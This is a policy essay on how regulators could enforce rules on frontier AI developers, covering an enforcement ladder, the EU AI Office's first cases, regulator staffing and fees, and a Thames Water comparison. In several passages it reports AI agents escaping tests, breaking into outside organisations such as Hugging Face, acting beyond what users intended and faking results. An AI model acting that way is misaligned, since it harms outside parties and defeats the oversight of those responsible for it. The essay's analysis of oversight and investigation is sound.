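Suppose the figures are accurate and Developer D has missed its limit three months in a row. The regulator still has to make D pay and fix the problem, and D probably has far more engineers and lawyers than the regulator. Regulators usually start with steps that need little evidence and keep the severe ones for firms that don't respond. The European Union has had a full set of these powers over AI developers since August 2026. The British and American testing agencies can publish their findings but can't order a developer to act on them.

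### From a request for data to a suspension

An enforcement ladder for AI developers could have six steps. The times in the table are rough estimates based on the EU's first cases and on utilities. Contested cases can take much longer than intended. About five years passed between the first anonymous letter about Southern California Edison and the decision that fined it.

| Step | Evidence needed | Likely time | Who can take it in December 2026 |
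|---|---|---|---|
| Request for data | A reason to ask, such as a bad month or a press report | Weeks | The EU AI Office can compel an answer; AISI and CAISI can only ask |
| Published finding | Checked figures and the developer's reply to them | One to three months | All of them; AISI and CAISI already publish test results |
| Corrective plan | A cause that the developer can fix | One to three months to agree | European Commission |
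| Fine | Proof of a breach that will survive an appeal | One to five years | European Commission; California, through its courts; New York from January 2027 |
| Restriction on deployment | Signs that the danger is continuing | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | European Commission, for the EU market |
| Suspension | Signs that a narrower restriction would not work | The same | European Commission, for the EU market |

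For D, 62 unauthorised actions in one month would justify a request for logs, but not much more, since chance alone would produce such a month about one time in twenty. Three such months in a row would justify a published finding and a demand for a plan. The regulator could then fine D for failing to carry out the plan within three months, on top of the $2 million it owes for each excess action. The next step would be to limit D to 5 million tasks a month.

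Getting that far would take most of a year, so the regulator must also be able to skip steps. If one of D's agents plants malicious code in hospital software, the regulator should restrict that kind of agent the same day and investigate afterwards. It has to prove that D broke a rule before it can fine D, but it can restrict the agents for a week if it has good reason to think they might do the same thing again.

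### The European Union's first cases

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models for testing, require a provider to reduce risks and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Member states share enforcement of the rest of the AI Act.

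The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

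In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken into outside organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, it had apparently not fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

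Almost five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the case was still on the lowest step of the ladder. Ofwat took longer to investigate Southern Water, but a sewage works doesn't change much during an investigation, whereas an AI developer may have replaced the model by the time one ends.

The Commission's lawyers also face an argument about whether the AI Act applies at all. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources add that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

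The official's answer is sensible as policy, but a court may reject it. It would also make the developer's duties depend on where the victims are. If an escaped agent attacked only Australian servers, the EU might have no case, even though the developer had been just as careless. Legislators elsewhere could avoid this dispute by writing a law that covers what a developer's agents do on its own computers, whether or not the model is on sale. D's contract already covers such use, because it counts the tasks D's agents do for D's own staff.

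### Regulators' resources

Before its powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The research group Pour Demain thinks this is too few and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* According to the European Parliament's summary, recent EU legislation promises the Office "adequate" resources, without giving a number.

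A regulator may find it harder to recruit the right people than to fund more posts. The EU AI Office was slow to fill some of its most senior posts, including the head of its safety unit and the lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It has since appointed the adviser. The Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn over $1 million.

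If 40 people worked only on supervising five frontier developers, there would be eight for each. NRC inspectors spent 5,000 hours a year on standard inspections at a typical two-reactor nuclear plant, which is roughly three people's full-time work. Eight isn't obviously too few by that standard, but a reactor hardly changes between inspections, and its inspectors can rely on decades of engineering standards. The AI Office's staff have to invent many of their tests, and they also have other providers to supervise.

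Money and legal access matter as much as headcount. The table compares the AI bodies with three established regulators, including Ofgem, which regulates energy companies in Great Britain.

| Body | Main source of money | Access to what it supervises | Can it penalise a firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU budget | Can demand information and access to models | Yes, through the Commission |
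| UK AISI | Government budget | By agreement with developers | No |
| US CAISI | Federal budget | By agreement, or by downloading open-weight models | No |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | State budget | Incident reports and published documents | Yes, through the courts |
| Ofwat | Fees from water companies | Can demand internal documents | Yes |
| Ofgem | Fees from energy companies | Can demand information from licensed companies | Yes |
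| US NRC | Mostly fees from plants | Inspects plants in person | Yes, and it can shut a reactor |

Only the AI Office can both test models and penalise developers. California can penalise them but depends on what they report. All four AI bodies depend on politicians for their budgets, whereas the firms pay for most of the work of the other three. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, who said an early draft of the House legislation was "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

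### What it cost to investigate one incident

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how much work serious enforcement would take. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts, according to Redwood Research.

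Nobody could read all this unaided in the time available, so the investigators used AI models to analyse it. METR (2026) estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI supplied the credits free and raised its usual limits on how fast a customer can use its models. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* notes that the model that did the analysis came from the same family as the agents under investigation.

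OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR disclosed these limits and stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. The investigation was valuable, and OpenAI didn't have to allow it. But a company that can choose the dates, supply the tools and end the visit has a lot of influence over what investigators find, even if it never uses it. A model from the same family as the agents it is checking might also overlook the same things they do.

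The $400,000 covers one incident and excludes salaries. METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Analysing all of them at that price would cost $17.6 million in credits, though most would surely cost much less because few involve hundreds of agents. Even so, a regulator couldn't investigate each of D's 50 monthly unauthorised actions this way, because at $400,000 each the credits alone would cost $20 million a month. It would have to count the ordinary ones and investigate only the severe ones.

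METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data. A law could require developers to provide this access and the computing power, and let the regulator choose the scope. The regulator should also run part of the analysis on a competitor's model. The developer would still bear much of the cost, but it couldn't withdraw its help if the findings became embarrassing.

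### Thames Water

Even a regulator with ample evidence may not dare to use its strongest powers. Thames Water, which has about 16 million customers in London and the south-east of England, is a current example. In May 2025 the water regulator, Ofwat, fined it £122.7 million, mostly for failures in its sewage operations and the rest for improper dividends. Ofwat later let the company postpone most of the payment.

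Thames Water says it also owes net performance penalties of £140 million for 2025–26, in 2022–23 prices. Its pollution penalty rose from £22 million to £64 million, even though it had 18% fewer incidents, because Ofwat had raised the rates and added a separate commitment on serious pollution. Thames has asked to defer part of its penalties, saying this would smooth customers' bills over the next few years. Its first bill reductions would come to £46 million under the draft figures, about a third of the £140 million.

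Thames can't afford to pay much more. Its debts reached £19.8 billion in September 2026, and its profit for the half-year fell by almost two-thirds to £156 million, according to LBC's *Profits fall and debts rise for Thames Water in heatwave-hit first half*. It had 77 supply failures in those six months, compared with about 25 in a normal year. Its lenders had to agree to another £2.4 billion to keep it from running out of cash at the end of the year.

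The creditors have made what they call their final rescue offer. According to LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*, they would invest £3.5 billion, lend more than £6.5 billion and write off £6.4 billion, or 40% of what Thames owes them. They would also put £1.47 billion into a fund to fix the company's problems. In return, they want certain performance penalties waived for a time.

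The fund equals more than ten years of penalties at the 2025–26 level, so customers might well gain from the exchange if the money pays for work that Thames would not otherwise have done. But while the waiver lasts, another bad year will cost the owners less. Ofwat is expected to decide early in 2027, and the government can veto the deal. Thames has also agreed with senior creditors to push back its 2027 debts to March 2028, which needs approval at a court hearing on 13 January (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn*).

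A threat doesn't work if carrying it out would hurt the state more than backing down. Suppose, using invented figures, that another fine of £300 million would push a water company into insolvency, which would cost the government £3 billion. The company can work out that the government would rather forgo the fine, so it has little reason to fear one.

A threat to a company's owners is more credible than a threat to its service. Special administration would keep the water running, but Thames's investors could lose a lot of money. The government rejected the creditors' earlier offer as inadequate, and the alternative was temporary nationalisation. The creditors then raised the write-off from 30% to 40% and the fund from £858 million to £1.47 billion. The prospect of losing the company seems to have influenced them more than years of fines had influenced its managers.

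### Are AI developers indispensable?

A government may rely on an AI developer as much as on a water company. D may reasonably doubt that anyone will suspend its products if its models help run the army, ministers expect it to produce economic growth, and officials worry about falling behind China. Governments become attached to particular technology firms. In November 2026, President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors of the chipmaker Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, who had resigned, according to Lau and colleagues.

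But the parallel with Thames fails in several ways. D can afford its penalties, so the regulator doesn't have to choose between letting D off and bankrupting it. Nobody else could supply London if Thames stopped pumping, whereas most of D's customers could use an older model or a competitor's while its newest was suspended. And a government that relies on developers may still restrict them, as the Trump administration did with Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026.

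The argument about China is strongest against slowing down every American developer at once, and much weaker against limiting only the one with the worst record, since the others can carry on. Some safety failures would also help China directly. If D protected its model weights so badly that a foreign government could steal them, it would make no sense to excuse D in the name of competition.

In other respects, AI developers are harder to threaten. A government can put administrators in charge of Thames because the pipes will stay where they are, but if it did the same to D, the researchers could resign the next day. D could also withdraw from a market, which Thames can't do. If the EU provided 20% of D's revenue, D would lose $4 billion a year by leaving, so it would probably prefer to comply with any order that cost less. But if it did leave, European hospitals that used its agents would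 suffer too, and D might hope that they would lobby for it.

A regulator should therefore make threats it could stand to carry out. It could limit how many tasks D's coding agents perform, or delay D's next release, while leaving hospitals and the army with the models they already use. Those customers should also have a tested way to switch to another developer. The argument would be quite different if only one developer had a model that the armed forces considered essential. That developer's position would be closer to Thames's, but without an equivalent of special administration.

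### Who opposes stronger enforcement, and why

The biggest political dispute over AI regulation in the United States is about preemption, where federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. That December, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding.

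This pressure can weaken or block state AI laws without a statute or a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

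The industry's best argument is that state laws can contradict each other. Keith reported that at a panel in December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the data needed to do so. Schruers also argued that the cost falls hardest on small companies. CCIA's economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

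On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, replied that states act because Congress hasn't, and can try different approaches. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He objected to a proposed three-year ban on new state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC accepted that one national standard would be useful, but wanted Congress to match the strongest state laws.

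For catastrophic risks, a single standard seems better in principle, since D's agents behave the same way in every state, but the timing is a serious problem. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, points out that Congress can abolish state rules in a day, while the tests and assessors that would replace them may take years to build. In the meantime there would be no working rules. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state law in force until a federal body has shown that it can do the same job.

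The White House opposes slowing AI down mainly because it wants the United States to dominate the technology. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg notes that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase these tensions. The Commission may therefore hesitate to impose a large fine, whatever the evidence. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that competition with China is the argument he hears against safety rules. He sees it instead as a reason for American laboratories and universities to work with Chinese ones on shared safety metrics and tests.

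The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. A duty to meet a standard is hard to enforce before the standard exists. But the EU was wise to set fixed dates instead of waiting for the standards, because a company that expects further delays has little reason to prepare. The delay does not affect the duties of frontier developers.

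Companies lobby for weaker rules as well as for uniform ones. NetChoice, another trade group, objected that the audits in the early House draft could expose trade secrets. This is a fair concern about any outsider who reads D's logs, but confidentiality rules can deal with most of it, as they do for tax inspectors. Lobbying doesn't always succeed. Connecticut's governor signed the state's AI law after CCIA asked him to veto it.

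Developers now support some compulsory checks. CBS News reported in September that OpenAI supports federal audits. Khan explains that under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but couldn't block it even after a bad result, whereas Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or reverse a deployment that fails. Large developers have selfish reasons to support audits, which reassure customers and which they can afford more easily than new competitors can. OpenAI's blueprint also includes preempting state laws. The audits can still be useful, but legislators should check whether the parts a developer supports would ever force it to change anything.

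American politics may become more favourable in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues put the new majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Congressional committees can investigate developers without the president's consent, so for the next two years hearings and subpoenas may be easier to get than new powers for a regulator.

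### What a small regulator can do

Fees from developers would make a regulator less dependent on yearly budgets. If five developers each paid $20 million, it would have $100 million a year. It could employ 200 people at an average cost of $300,000 and still have $40 million for computing, enough for 100 investigations as expensive as METR's. The $20 million fee would be 0.1% of D's revenue. The legislature should set the fee by a formula so that D can't bargain over it. It must also exempt the regulator from ordinary pay scales, because extra money won't attract many experts if the top salary remains $120,000.

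Automatic penalties save work and make favours more visible. If D owes $2 million for each excess action under a published formula, nobody has to decide each month whether to punish it, and a minister who wants to excuse D has to do so openly. But automatic penalties depend on accurate figures, and Thames shows that politicians and regulators may still come under pressure to defer or waive them. A formula also cannot cover events that nobody foresaw, so it can only replace the routine part of enforcement.

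Time limits on decisions prevent a case from dragging on for five years, but their effect depends heavily on what happens when the regulator misses one. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI hadn't finished evaluating it in time. Suppose CAISI can properly evaluate ten models a year and developers release 16. Six would reach the public without a full evaluation, and developers would gain from keeping CAISI understaffed. If a missed deadline blocked the release instead, developers would have a reason to lobby for more staff, but an incompetent regulator could delay a safe model indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to pause the time limit while the regulator waits for information from the developer, and to allow only a limited release if the regulator is late.

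Countries could save effort by sharing test results. If Britain, the EU and the United States each tested the same 12 models a year, they would run 36 evaluations, many of them almost identical. If they divided up the work and repeated a quarter of the tests to catch mistakes, they would run 15. Each government would still decide how to act on the results. Cyber and biological tests may involve secrets that governments won't share, and the present quarrel over European technology laws makes cooperation harder. Ordinary tests of agents' conduct would be the easiest to start with because they need no classified information.

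A regulator can also borrow experts from the industry. Conflict rules usually bar them from cases about their employer or its competitors, but in an industry with five frontier developers this excludes every important case. Someone on loan from D could still help design tests, as long as D's competitors could see and criticise the tests and D didn't learn the final questions. She should give up any shares in D and wait perhaps a year before returning to a job that deals with the regulator. For investigations, it would be better to borrow people from universities and security firms, although many of those have developers as clients.

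The easiest remedy is to use fewer metrics. Each one needs a definition, an audit and someone to settle disputes. If checking one metric at one developer takes one person's full-time work, a team of 40 can handle eight metrics at five developers. A set of 25, like United Utilities' performance commitments, would take 125 people. But with fewer metrics, D has more room to neglect whatever the regulator doesn't measure. A small regulator might therefore tie money to only three, such as ordinary unauthorised actions, severe ones and the time D takes to detect them. Checking these would take 15 of the 40 people, leaving 25 to run unannounced tests and look for problems that none of the metrics cover.
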